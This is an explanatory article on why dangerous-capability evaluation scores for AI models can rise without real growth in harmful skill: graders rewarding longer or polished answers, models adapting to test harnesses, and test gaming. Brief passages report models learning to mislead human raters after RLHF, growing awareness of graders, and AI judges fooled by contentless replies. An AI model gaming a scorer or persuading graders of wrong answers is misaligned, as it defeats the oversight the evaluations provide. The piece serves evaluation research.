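# Benign explanations for rising dangerous-capability scores: writing quality, interface familiarity and test gaming

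## Dangerous-capability scores and what can move them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model has, or gives its user, a skill that could cause serious harm, such as designing a weapon, breaking into computer systems or working unsupervised for long stretches. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run their own. Scores have mostly risen from one generation of models to the next. The obvious explanation is that the harmful skill has grown. A benign explanation attributes the rise to something else, such as better-written answers, a model or user who has become better at handling the test's software, or training that fitted the model to the test.

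*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a capability as dangerous when it clearly weakens a barrier between a particular actor and a harmful outcome. A skill can be impressive without meeting this definition. An evaluation should therefore measure what the model adds to the tools and knowledge that the actor already has. That contribution can differ widely between a novice and a state laboratory.

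### Five kinds of test

Evaluators mostly use five kinds of test. The table shows how each would measure a harmless skill, baking bread.

| Kind of test | The bread version | What counts towards the score | Who marks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | The model picks the likeliest cause of a dense loaf from five options | Share of correct choices | A program with an answer key |
| Long answer with a rubric | The model writes a full plan for a sourdough loaf | Points on the rubric, a list of what a good plan must contain | An expert or another AI model |
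| Agent task with tools | The model gets records of 500 past bakes and writes code to predict how far a loaf will rise | Accuracy on bakes that it has not seen | A program |
| Expert red-teaming | Master bakers spend a day trying to invent a new bread with the model's help | Ratings of the help and of the recipe | The bakers themselves |
| Uplift trial | Forty beginners bake a loaf, half with the model and half with only the internet | The gap between the two groups | Judges who taste the loaves |

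Automatically marked question sets made up a large part of published biology testing in mid-2025. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, put their share at about 40% of the biological-risk evaluations at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind. Some of the questions resemble a textbook quiz. In ProtocolQA, the model has to find an error that the question-writers planted in a public laboratory protocol, although a real attacker could look up the correct version. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has harder questions about faults in complex virology work, often with images, and its writers tried to use only questions whose answers nobody could find online.

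Longer answers need a grader with some judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the technical report published with the model in September, gives the fullest recent account of how a developer combines tests with such answers with other kinds of test. In one exercise, Anthropic paired five biologists with specialists in language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Independent experts graded the plans and could not reliably tell the teams with a plant pathologist from the teams without one. Anthropic takes this to mean that the model let generalists make up most of the gap in expertise. It could also mean that written plans are a poor way to detect expertise.

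Scores on agent tasks depend less on a grader's judgment. To test Mythos 5.1, the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics supplied a set of RNA sequences, each with a measured value. The model did not know what the values meant. It had two hours of tool time, a graphics processor and a million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) to predict the values of further sequences and design new ones with high values. Dyno checked the predictions against its unpublished measurements and compared the results with those of 57 people who had done the same task since 2018. A score on an agent task always depends on both the model and the harness, which is the software around the model in a test, including its time limits, tools, prompts and memory.

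In red-teaming, the experts who work with the model also rate it. Anthropic's uplift scale runs from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insight on the level of a world-leading expert). A separate scale from 0 to 3 rates the feasibility of the resulting plan. The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median uplift of 2. Two of the chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Ratings of one model on one scale can thus vary widely, which matters when interpreting a one-point change in a median.

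Uplift trials come closest to measuring what a model adds, but their results depend on which outcome they measure. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, using models from mid-2025, which found no significant effect on completing a multi-stage procedure. A model may help people write a protocol much more than it helps them carry out the lab work.

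### From a score to a decision

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for catastrophic risks, ties safeguards to two levels of chemical and biological capability. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy known kinds of weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can stand in for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons of that kind. (The company's *Risk Report* (2026) of August records a revision of the CB-2 threshold.)

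For CB-1, Anthropic set thresholds for "notable" capability in advance. On two long-form virology tasks, in which the model designs the whole process of acquiring a pathogen, the threshold was a score above 0.80. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On the VCT, the threshold was 0.221, the average score of expert virologists who, as Ho and Berg note, had internet access and answered questions in their own sub-areas. The model scored 0.58. It fell short on a third test, which involved designing DNA that gets past the checks of companies that synthesise it. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for only one pathogen out of ten, while even the "low concern" threshold required meeting them for all ten.

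Anthropic concluded from these results that the model's capabilities *may* cross CB-1, and treated the model as if they did. It put in place classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, controls on who may bypass them, a bounty for reporting ways around them, and security against theft of the model.

The CB-2 decision shows that test scores alone don't determine how a model is classified. Mythos 5.1 beat the 75th percentile of human participants on the RNA task, which was one of the thresholds for CB-2, and passed another threshold on predicting whether modified shells of a harmless virus would assemble. Anthropic still judged that it fell short of CB-2, because people who had worked with the model found that it produced few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, sometimes misrepresented findings from the literature, and wrote laboratory plans that ignored stated constraints. Anthropic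 calls the automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" for the decision. It still added wider restrictions on dual-use biology, and did the same three weeks later for another model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

Anthropic announced a successor to Mythos 5.1 in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the new model did not reach CB-2, but complained that nobody outside Anthropic knows what higher score would have triggered it. Some published thresholds are puzzling too. In a 2025 uplift trial of Claude Opus 4, the group with only the internet scored 25%, and the threshold for significant additional risk was five times that baseline. Ho and Berg asked whether that meant a score of 125%. Anthropic had not published the scale's range or the rubric.

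They argue more generally that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because the test leaves out so much of the real task. Anthropic said it tightened its protections for Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out the danger. A rising score therefore mostly weakens the case that a model adds little risk, and someone who offers a benign explanation for the rise is arguing that part of that case still holds.

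### Target skill and artefact

Whether they should get it depends on what the test measures. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) draws on psychometrics, the science of mental testing, to separate a criterion, which an evaluator can observe directly, from a construct, which an evaluator can only infer. The share of textbook algebra questions that a model gets right is a criterion, while mathematical reasoning is a construct. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond the test result. If a model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the claim that it reasons like a human expert needs much more additional evidence than the claim that it can do textbook linear algebra.

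Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its users have in mind. According to Salaudeen and colleagues, the test should capture all the components of the construct and nothing else. The DNA test fails on both counts. Anthropic says its automatic marking may exclude workable approaches and may pass designs that would never yield a functioning virus. The company doubts that the scores meaningfully indicate whether the designs are biologically viable, and it plans to retire the test.

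The target skill, or construct, is the harmful competence that a test is meant to measure. An artefact is the part of a score, or of a change in it, that does not come from the target skill. Artefacts occur wherever the "only" condition fails. The same feature can be an artefact for one claim and part of the target skill for another. For example, clear prose is irrelevant to the claim that a model knows virology, but much more relevant to the claim that it can teach a beginner.

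The usual benign explanations for a rising score are three artefacts: writing quality, interface familiarity and test gaming. Writing quality raises scores when graders give more marks to answers that are clearer, fuller or better organised, although the science is no better. Interface familiarity raises scores when the model or its user gets better at operating the test's tools, formats and prompts. Test gaming raises scores when training fits the model to the test, or when the model finds a way to satisfy the scorer without doing the task.

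### A simple model of a rising score

It helps to write the change in a score as a sum:

change in score = (weight × change in target skill) + sum of (weight × change in each artefact) + noise

A weight is the number of points the test awards for one unit of improvement. Noise is the effect of chance, such as which attempts the evaluators sampled or how strict a grader was that day.

In an invented example, a model's score on a rubric-marked test rises from 40 to 62 out of 100 between two generations. Suppose we could measure the target skill and each of the three artefacts on a ten-point scale.

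| Invented example | Change | Weight on this test | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target skill | +2 | 4 | 8 |
| Writing quality | +3 | 2 | 6 |
| Interface familiarity | +1 | 3 | 3 |
| Test gaming | +2 | 2 | 4 |
| Noise | | | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **22** |

The skill did grow, but it accounted for 8 of the 22 points. Now suppose the same two models take a multiple-choice test. Writing has a weight of zero, since nobody reads any prose. Let the target skill have a weight of 5, the interface 1 and gaming 4 (answer keys are easy to memorise), with noise of −1. The rise is 10 + 0 + 1 + 8 − 1 = 18 points. A good part of the rise on each test is artefact, and the artefacts differ, so the similar totals don't confirm each other, though they could easily be read that way. Because the weights depend on the test and the changes on the model, results from several tests can help to separate the terms,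 though doing so with real data takes statistical care.

A recent software change gives some idea of how much small factors can move a score. Anthropic updated its VCT software to support the reasoning settings of newer models. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their ranking. Anthropic does not regard these deviations as meaningful differences in CB-1 capabilities. A gap of 0.03 or 0.04 between models on this test probably doesn't need an explanation.

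Treating a score as a sum of separate contributions is a simplification. Near the top of the scale, few points remain to be gained, so a large gain in skill may barely raise the score. The sum also works badly when an artefact prevents a model from scoring at all. A model that cannot open the test's files will score zero regardless of its skill, and fixing the files lets all of that skill affect the score at once.

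### Trend and level

The equation describes the change between the two tests, so it leaves out whatever stayed the same, including the skill the model had at the start. An artefact can therefore account for the whole trend even when the model's skill is at a dangerous level.

In another invented case, a model scores 30 on a hacking test, its successor scores 75 a year later, and an investigation finds that the entire rise is an artefact. If the successor's training data contained the answers, its real skill is still worth about 30 and the alarm was false. But if the old harness crashed whenever the model tried to use a tool, and someone has since repaired it, the older model's skill was already worth about 75. The hazard had then been there for a year without anyone noticing, so this benign explanation for the rise is a reason to worry about the older model too.

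Anything that keeps a score below the model's actual skill can produce the second situation. Refusals can lower scores, which is why Anthropic took several of its scores from a helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1, a version without the training to refuse. Easy tests can also hide skill. When people first compared the April version of Claude Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scores on many of the cyber benchmarks were close to the maximum. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the Claude model was much better at developing exploits (working attacks on software flaws), but this was hard to see until harder tests came out. The gap on the new tests reflected a difference in skill that already existed.

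Interface problems may also have lowered the results for Mythos 5.2. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Anthropic reports that teams working with the model had significant operational problems, which it attributed partly to particular product surfaces and tool use and not necessarily to the model's capability. If the next release fixes those problems, the teams' results will improve, and some of that improvement will reflect what Mythos 5.2 could already do.

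When an artefact inflates the current score instead, the size of the margin matters. Suppose half of Mythos 5.1's 0.58 on the VCT were artefact. The remaining 0.29 would still beat the expert average of 0.221. On the first long-form virology task, where the model scored 0.81 against a mark of 0.80, removing an artefact worth 0.02 would put the score below that mark.

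## How better writing raises a grade

An artefact of 0.02 on that virology task is plausible. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, a change in the model's writing seems to have lowered its score on the same task by more than that. The same mechanism can also raise a score.

### From answer to mark

The model gets a task, such as writing out a complete laboratory procedure, and returns several pages of text. A grader goes through the rubric item by item, looks for the passage that deals with each item, and decides whether it deserves the points. The evaluators add up the points and divide by the maximum:

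score = sum of (points for the item × mentioned × accepted) ÷ total points

"Mentioned" is 1 if the answer deals with the item at all and 0 otherwise. "Accepted" is 1 if the grader approves of what the answer offers on that item, with partial credit possible. Knowing more science will raise a model's score on both terms, but so will writing down the same science differently.

Length mostly affects the "mentioned" term. A rubric usually breaks a procedure into sub-steps and gives points for each, so a model that has learned ten sub-steps but includes only six in its answer gets points for six. If its successor has learned the same ten and includes them all, the score rises even though the newer model has learned nothing more. A longer answer can also score higher by listing alternatives. If it offers three possible temperatures for a step, it has three chances of including the one on the grader's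 sheet, and a lenient grader won't always take points off for the other two.

Headings in the same order as the rubric help the grader find facts that are easy to miss in one dense paragraph. Fluent structure and a confident tone affect the "accepted" term. When each step leads smoothly into the next, the grader has few reasons to stop and check whether the steps fit together. Confidence matters because checking takes time. According to Anthropic, the chemists who worked with Mythos 5 found that it gave figures with the same confidence whether it had sourced, interpolated or invented them, and could tell which only by deriving the figures again. A grader whose rubric asks for a buffer concentration, and who has thirty more answers to read, will probably accept a precise number.

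Models may also learn to write for whoever grades them. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's awareness of a grader increased during training, and that suppressing this awareness inside the model changed how it communicated in coding tasks. Nobody has shown the same for virology answers.

### A longer answer that fails

Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model can write a procedure for making yoghurt, using a 40-point rubric. One model writes a short procedure that works. Another writes three times as much, with headings, a timetable and a page on storage, but its procedure fails because it tells the reader to stir in the live bacteria while the milk is still at 85 °C, which kills them.

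| Rubric item (invented) | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the milk to 85 °C and hold it there | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cool it to about 43 °C before adding the bacteria | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Choose and measure the starter culture | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Keep the mixture warm for six to eight hours | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Clean the jars, spoon and thermometer | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Recognise when the yoghurt has set | 6 | 2 | 5 |
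| Store it, label it, and find the fault if it fails | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| **Total** | **40** | **24** | **35** |

The short answer scores only 0.60, although following it produces yoghurt. The long answer scores 0.88, above the threshold of 0.80, but its cooling error would kill the bacteria and leave warm milk. The grader spotted the error and correctly took off all four points, but the rubric treats cooling as one of seven items even though every later step depends on it.

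The short answer lost most of its 16 points on hygiene, storage and the signs of setting. The model that wrote it may know all of that and would have explained it if asked. So the rubric overrates the procedure in the other answer and possibly underrates this model's knowledge.

### When Mythos 5 wrote less

Anthropic's long-form virology tasks also give points for many small parts. Each task requires the model to design a workflow and write laboratory protocols, according to Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on Task 1, compared with 0.81 for Mythos Preview and 0.82 for Opus 4.7. After reviewing the answers, Anthropic attributed the lower score to Mythos 5 typically writing less than Opus 4.7 and often skipping "granular sub-steps that the rubric explicitly rewards". The company did not consider this a true regression in the capabilities relevant to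 CB-1.

The longer record makes this more plausible. The table compares Task 1 scores from four of Anthropic's cards with scores on the VCT, the multiple-choice virology test, which doesn't involve grading prose.

| Model, roughly in order of release | Task 1 (long written answer) | VCT (multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.845 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
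| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

The oldest model has the best score for its written answer and the worst score on the multiple-choice test. Virology skill is unlikely to have declined in written answers while improving in multiple choice, so the Task 1 score probably also reflects something else, and answer length is a good candidate.

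A change in reporting may also explain some of the fall. For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported the highest score from any tested version of the model. For Mythos 5, it used one earlier helpful-only version for these tests, and a single score is lower on average than the best of several. Chance could also produce a difference of 0.04 if each model made only a few attempts.

Anthropic could easily have tested its explanation by asking Mythos 5 for a complete answer with every sub-step and having the same grader mark it. A rise from 0.77 to about 0.82 would have supported the explanation, and no change would have counted against it. Anthropic reports no such run. It also gives no word counts and doesn't separate points lost to omissions from points lost to mistakes. It compares length only with Opus 4.7, although Mythos 5 also scored lower than Mythos Preview.

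If skipping sub-steps can lower a model's score by 0.05, a later model that includes them can gain 0.05 without knowing any more virology. On Task 1, that is enough to move a score from just below the 0.80 threshold to just above it. With Mythos 5.1, the Task 1 score rose from 0.77 to 0.81, and Anthropic did not discuss answer length when it reported the result. Longer answers may have caused the rise, but the Task 2 scores are a reason for doubt, because they fell from 0.94 for Mythos Preview to 0.91 for Mythos 5 and 0.87 for Mythos 5.1. If Mythos 5.1 had simply written longer answers on every task, its Task 2 score should have risen too.

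The writing has changed again since then. Anthropic said in November that testers found Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 clearer communicators than their predecessors. Clearer answers aren't necessarily longer, but an evaluator comparing grades across these generations can't assume the style stayed the same.

### What graders respond to

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on people. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. People had between three and ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer was right. After the training, the model convinced more people but did not get more answers right. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems. Nobody had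 trained the model to deceive, but on the reading questions it had learnt, among other things, to pick or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for a wrong answer.

More recent work suggests that both people and AI graders react to surface features. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu, King and colleagues (2025) collected votes from people who compared answers by models with web search. They tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave AI graders a correct reference solution and a reply with no content, such as a single colon or the words "Thought process:". The graders often marked even these replies as correct.

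It is unclear how far this carries over to dangerous-capability tests. A virologist with a rubric and several hours is harder to impress than a website visitor, and a realistic protocol is much more than a single colon. Anthropic's published trial results suggest that expert graders judge more than the prose. In a trial with Opus 4.6, biologists wrote reports on novel biological workflows, and those who had the model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic reported that the graders still did not broadly consider any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed. In a later trial, graders of plans written with Mythos Preview noticed that the model had elaborated users' unworkable ideas without questioning them.

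People are less reliable when they rate work they helped produce. Expert red-teamers graded their own Mythos 5 scenarios as largely feasible, while stress-testing in the same round found critical gaps in every plan by the five non-expert teams. The teams' lesser expertise may explain the whole difference, but part of it could come from who did the grading. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview noticed that the model helped most where the user knew least. One of them cautioned Anthropic that this impression might partly reflect how hard it is to recognise errors outside one's own field.

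### Two readings of the plant-disease exercises

That worry applies to the exercise in which biologists used Mythos 5.1 to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Anthropic had run the same exercise with Mythos 5 in June. In both exercises, the disease was caused by a version of the rice blast fungus that resists an RNA-based treatment.

| | Mythos 5 (June) | Mythos 5.1 (September) |
|---|---|---|
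| Teams with a plant-disease specialist | 3 | 2 |
| Teams with a general microbiologist | 3 | 3 |
| Result | Two generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility | Specialist teams scored slightly higher overall; one generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure |

Anthropic does not say whether the June graders knew which team had written which plan. It says that one set of graders rated all the teams in September. Those graders failed to tell the two kinds of plan apart, which suggests that nobody had told them who wrote each plan, though Anthropic does not describe any blinding.

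Frontier Design Group, which ran the September exercise with Anthropic, thought the model closed most of the gap in expertise. A sceptic could reply that the gap remained and the graders missed it because the model wrote well.

Every team had the model, so polished writing can't have given the generalists an advantage over the specialists. It could, however, have made all the plans look alike and so reduced the differences in marks. In June, three of the six teams were generalists, and they took the top two places. If graders saw both kinds of team as equally good and only chance decided the order, that would happen one time in five (3/6 × 2/5). The result is therefore weak evidence that the generalists were better, and it is compatible with marks that barely responded to expertise.

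The September result is harder for the sceptic to explain. The specialists noticed that several resistance genes acting on connected pathways would impose a trade-off, which the model had not flagged. Frontier Design Group attributes the specialists' small lead to this kind of attention to detail. If that is right, the graders could detect some differences in substance despite the prose, and those differences were small. But the comparison had only two specialist teams and three generalist ones, so a small lead could also be luck.

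Neither exercise included plans written without the model. Suppose graders can easily tell a specialist's unaided plan from a generalist's, but can't once both have the model. Then the model has either removed the difference in quality or hidden it, and a close check for errors could show which. If graders can't tell even the unaided plans apart, we can learn very little about the model from the exercise. Unaided plans would be hard to get, since seven of nine participants in September thought the task impossible without the model, but an easier task or a longer deadline would help.

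Estimates of time saved have a similar weakness. Graders of the June plans thought the teams would have needed 40 to 95 working days without AI tools. They had to base this on the finished documents, and a longer, more detailed document looks like more work whether or not the details are good.

For the November models, Anthropic switched to tasks about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare-earth elements. In the passages that thezvi quotes, a team of phage experts wrote the report with the highest overall rating, and no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The passages also mention literature that was only shallowly relevant to the problem and an inflated sense of novelty. Good prose might be expected to hide these faults, but they were noticed anyway. On balance, the evidence suggests that the model did narrow the gap in the crop exercises, but we can't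 estimate by how much because no one has grown the rice.

### Taking style out of the comparison

The simplest way to check how much of a rise comes from style is to match the length of the answers. Evaluators can give both models the same word limit, or compare only answers of similar length. But a word limit also tests how well a model chooses what to leave out, and a procedure with forty necessary steps may not fit. Comparing only answers of similar length discards the rest of the data, and if the new model always writes twice as much, there will be no pairs to compare. Cutting long answers off at a fixed point is worse, because it removes whatever the model put last.

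Regression uses all the answers and estimates what the comparison would look like at equal length. Dubois, Galambosi, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, developed a widely used version for a benchmark in which an AI grader picks the better of two answers. They model the probability that model *m* beats a baseline *b* on instruction *x* as

P(*m* wins) = logistic[ (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL / σ) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ ]

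The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with 0 becoming 50%. The term θₘ − θ_b stands for the general difference in quality. ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, σ is the typical size of that difference, and φ measures how strongly the grader responds to it. The tanh function levels off, so that extra length counts for less and less. The last term allows for the difficulty γₓ of the instruction, which may affect the two models differently. After fitting the model to the grader's choices, the evaluators delete the length term and average over all instructions:

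length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over *x* of logistic[ (θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ ]

Suppose two models are equally good, φ is 1, and *m*'s answers are longer by one σ. The length term is then tanh(1) = 0.76, and *m* wins 68% of the comparisons. Removing the length term gives the correct win rate of 50%. In a test by Dubois and colleagues, asking one model to be more concise or more verbose moved its ordinary win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%. The length-controlled rate moved between 41.9% and 51.6%, so the correction removed most but not all of the effect.

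Evaluators could likewise regress rubric scores on the model's generation, the logarithm of the word count and the number of headings. The coefficient for generation would then estimate the gain at equal length and number of headings. But length partly reflects knowledge. If the new model writes more because it knows more steps, the regression attributes some real skill to style and understates the gain. Publishing both the raw and the adjusted gain would let readers see how much the result depends on the adjustment.

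Rewriting the answers in a uniform style helps control for features that are hard to count, such as tone and flow. Another model or an editor puts every answer into the same plain format, with the same headings and no persuasive language, and the graders mark the rewritten versions. If a rise in scores disappears after rewriting, it probably came from presentation. But a capable rewriter may correct an error or fill in a missing step, and a careless one may drop an important detail, so someone has to compare the factual claims before and after. Rewriting also doesn't change what an answer covers, so a long yoghurt recipe that includes a page on storage would still include it.

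In blind grading, evaluators remove the names of models and teams, mix old and new answers in random order, and give them all to the same graders. This prevents graders from marking the newest model generously because they expect it to be better, and stops a stricter panel in one year from distorting the trend. Blind graders can still prefer polished prose, though, and those who have read a lot of model output may recognise a model by its style.

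Evaluators can test directly whether polished writing hides mistakes by planting errors. They take 20 sound protocols for something harmless, put one fatal error in each, and write a plain and a polished version of every protocol. Each grader sees only one version of any protocol. Suppose the graders catch 16 of the 20 errors in plain prose and 11 in polished prose. Polish then seems to have hidden five errors, but with so few protocols the gap could be chance, and a hundred protocols would be much better. The main weakness of this test is that planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than a model's own. Graders who suspect a trick will also read more carefully than usual.

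### Counting fatal errors

The yoghurt rubric would have worked much better with a separate count of errors that ruin the result. Anthropic used such a count in its virology protocol trials, for which Deloitte designed the task and the rubric. Biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons or defence wrote a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. According to Anthropic's Mythos Preview card, graders scored each protocol on a 96-point rubric and also checked it for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

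The cards confirm the averages quoted in second-hand accounts: 6.6 critical failures for protocols written with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 for those written with Mythos Preview. Ten people used Opus 4.6 and twelve used Mythos Preview, and both groups had three days. An earlier group of ten, which used Opus 4.5 and had an extra day, averaged 5.6. The worse result with the newer Opus model could be due to the shorter deadline or to chance, and both are reasons not to read too much into the improvement from 6.6 to 4.3. Anthropic calls the Mythos Preview protocols significantly better than those of the internet-only group, but claims only that they were better on average than the Opus 4.6 protocols.

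Points and fatal errors can be compared for some of the results. The figures for the Opus models come from Anthropic's February card. For Mythos Preview working without a human participant, *Section 2*, an online summary of the April card, gives the share of points from a chart.

| Protocols written with | Average share of points | Average critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 0.50 | 8.4 |
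| Opus 4.6 | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.61 | 5.6 |
| Mythos Preview, working alone | 0.68 | 4.0 |

Points and fatal-error counts put the models in the same order, so the points did not just reward padding. But they were a poor measure of how far apart the models were. Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 differed by only 0.02 in points, or about two points out of 96, but by almost two fatal errors. A protocol could also earn two-thirds of the points while containing four errors that each guaranteed failure.

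Even a count of fatal errors needs careful interpretation, because what matters is the chance of having none. If all 18 failures were equally likely and independent, an average of 6.6 would mean a 0.03% chance of a protocol with no fatal error, since (1 − 6.6/18)¹⁸ ≈ 0.0003. An average of 4.3 would mean about 0.7%, and an average of 1.8, 15%. Real errors cluster, so the true figures will differ, but this rough calculation shows how a drop from 6.6 to 4.3 can be a large relative improvement and still leave nearly every protocol useless. The best protocol in the Mythos Preview group had two critical failures.

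Anthropic used to treat an average below 4.5 fatal errors as an important signal, but in February it lowered the threshold to 1.8 after further analysis and advice from experts. Two months later, Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have met the old threshold but was far from meeting the new one. Anthropic argued that the stricter threshold better reflects the obstacles people meet when they take a complex protocol into a laboratory. That seems right, since few protocols with four fatal errors would ever work. Anthropic also published the change before the result.

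A count of fatal errors includes only those that the designers thought of and the grader noticed. Someone must also decide which errors are fatal, since a skilled technician may repair a mistake that would defeat a beginner. Coverage can still affect the count if graders treat a missing step as a failure, because a longer answer is less likely to miss one.

The most reliable way to keep writing quality from affecting a grade is to compare the result with a physical measurement, because better wording can't make a wrong prediction match the data. Dyno Therapeutics did this when it checked predictions about RNA sequences against its own laboratory data. But most of the worrying tasks don't produce a number that someone has already measured, and evaluators can't build a dangerous virus to grade a protocol. Anthropic says it couldn't test Mythos 5's biological designs in practice, and lists this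 as a limitation of its assessment. A harmless stand-in can help, such as a procedure with the same difficult steps for a virus that infects only bacteria, if success with the stand-in predicts success with the dangerous version.

### When clear writing is the hazard

All these controls treat style as a source of error, but someone might object that for some dangers, writing well is the skill being tested. Propaganda does its damage through prose, so removing the style from a model's answers would remove what evaluators want to measure. Instructions for beginners are a less extreme case, because beginners need small sub-steps and a clear order that experts can do without.

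The objection is correct for persuasion, which should be tested by measuring a text's effect on human readers. A grader's opinion of how persuasive the text sounds is a poor substitute, and so is the effect on an AI reader, which may be swayed by the same surface features as an AI grader. In a test of automated influence campaigns, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range of one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because scores seemed to have reached the test's ceiling and the targets were simulated people.

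For instructions, the objection is partly right. Anthropic considered it irrelevant to CB-1 that Mythos 5 skipped granular sub-steps, which may seem strange because CB-1 concerns people with a basic technical background, who are the most likely to need those steps. The best defence is that a real user can ask for more detail. If Mythos 5 would have supplied the missing steps on request, its shorter first answer made little difference to the help a determined beginner could get. But if it would have left gaps or made things up, the lower score reflected a real limit. Graders can't tell which is true from a single answer, but they could find out by asking a few follow-up questions.

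Clear writing also helps a beginner only as far as the content is correct. In the tests of Mythos 5.1, people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. A polished protocol with a fatal error may make a beginner more confident without making success more likely. To find out whether clarity adds to the danger, evaluators would have to give beginners either a clear or a clumsy version of the same correct instructions and compare how many complete a harmless equivalent of the task. Trials in real laboratories can do this. If more people succeeded with the clear version, clarity would be part of the target skill, and a rise in the score from clearer instructions would be a real warning.

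## How familiarity with tools and software raises a score

When a program checks whether the model found the answer, how well the model handles the harness can distort the score, but good prose does not raise it.

### One task, step by step

Cyber evaluators often use capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to break into a practice system and report a string of characters, the flag, hidden there. Much of what happens during an attempt depends on the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists how the harness builds the prompt, runs the tools, reads the model's output, handles retries, shortens the history and determines when to stop. The table shows how a model that knows how to break in can still fail.

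| Step | What happens | How a skilled model can lose the points |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The harness sends the task and a list of tools | The prompt doesn't mention that the system contains a flaw to exploit |
| Tool call | The model writes a command in the required format | It uses the format of the tools it trained with, and the harness can't read it |
| Returned output | The harness runs the command and sends back the result | It cuts off a long result just before the line that matters |
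| Memory | The harness shortens the record as it grows | It deletes a password that the model found an hour ago |
| Submission | The model hands in the flag and the scorer checks it | The model writes a full sentence where the scorer expects only the flag |

Training on similar tools recovers many of these points. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, points out that a model may have trained under particular conventions for using tools, so a harness can suit it well or badly before it starts reasoning about the task. A successor that has practised with similar software will write valid commands, note down important results and submit them in the right form. Its score rises even if it is no better at hacking and has never seen this test's questions.

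Small error rates matter a lot when a task takes many steps. Suppose that a single unreadable command ends the run. Then

score = (chance of solving the task with working tools) × (1 − e)ⁿ

where e is the chance that a command is unreadable and n is the number of commands. Take a model that would solve 60% of tasks if the tools always worked, on tasks that need 40 commands. With an error rate of 2%, it scores 27%. With an error rate of 0.2%, it scores 55%, so its score has doubled with no gain in skill. On tasks that need only five commands, the same improvement would raise the score from 54% to 59%. Real harnesses usually return an error message and let the model try again, which makes the loss much smaller.

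A rise concentrated on long tasks could come from interface familiarity or from growing skill, because longer tasks also tend to be harder.

Sometimes the software is entirely at fault. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark, ran three models on 642 tasks in several harnesses. In two of these harnesses, the model and the grader used different versions of Node, a program that runs JavaScript. In 13 runs, the model rebuilt a component with its own version, and the grader then crashed. That is a tiny share of the at least 3,852 runs in those two harnesses, but nobody would have found the cause from the scores alone.

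### From 5% to 100%

A much larger loss occurred in 2024, when Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that tests whether models can exploit memory errors in small programs. Meta concluded that current models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, noticed that Meta's prompt gave the model an entire source file and required the answer alone, in the data format JSON, so the model could not write out its reasoning or test its answer. They built Naptime, a harness that gave the model up to 16 steps to browse the code, run Python, use a debugger and check its solution.

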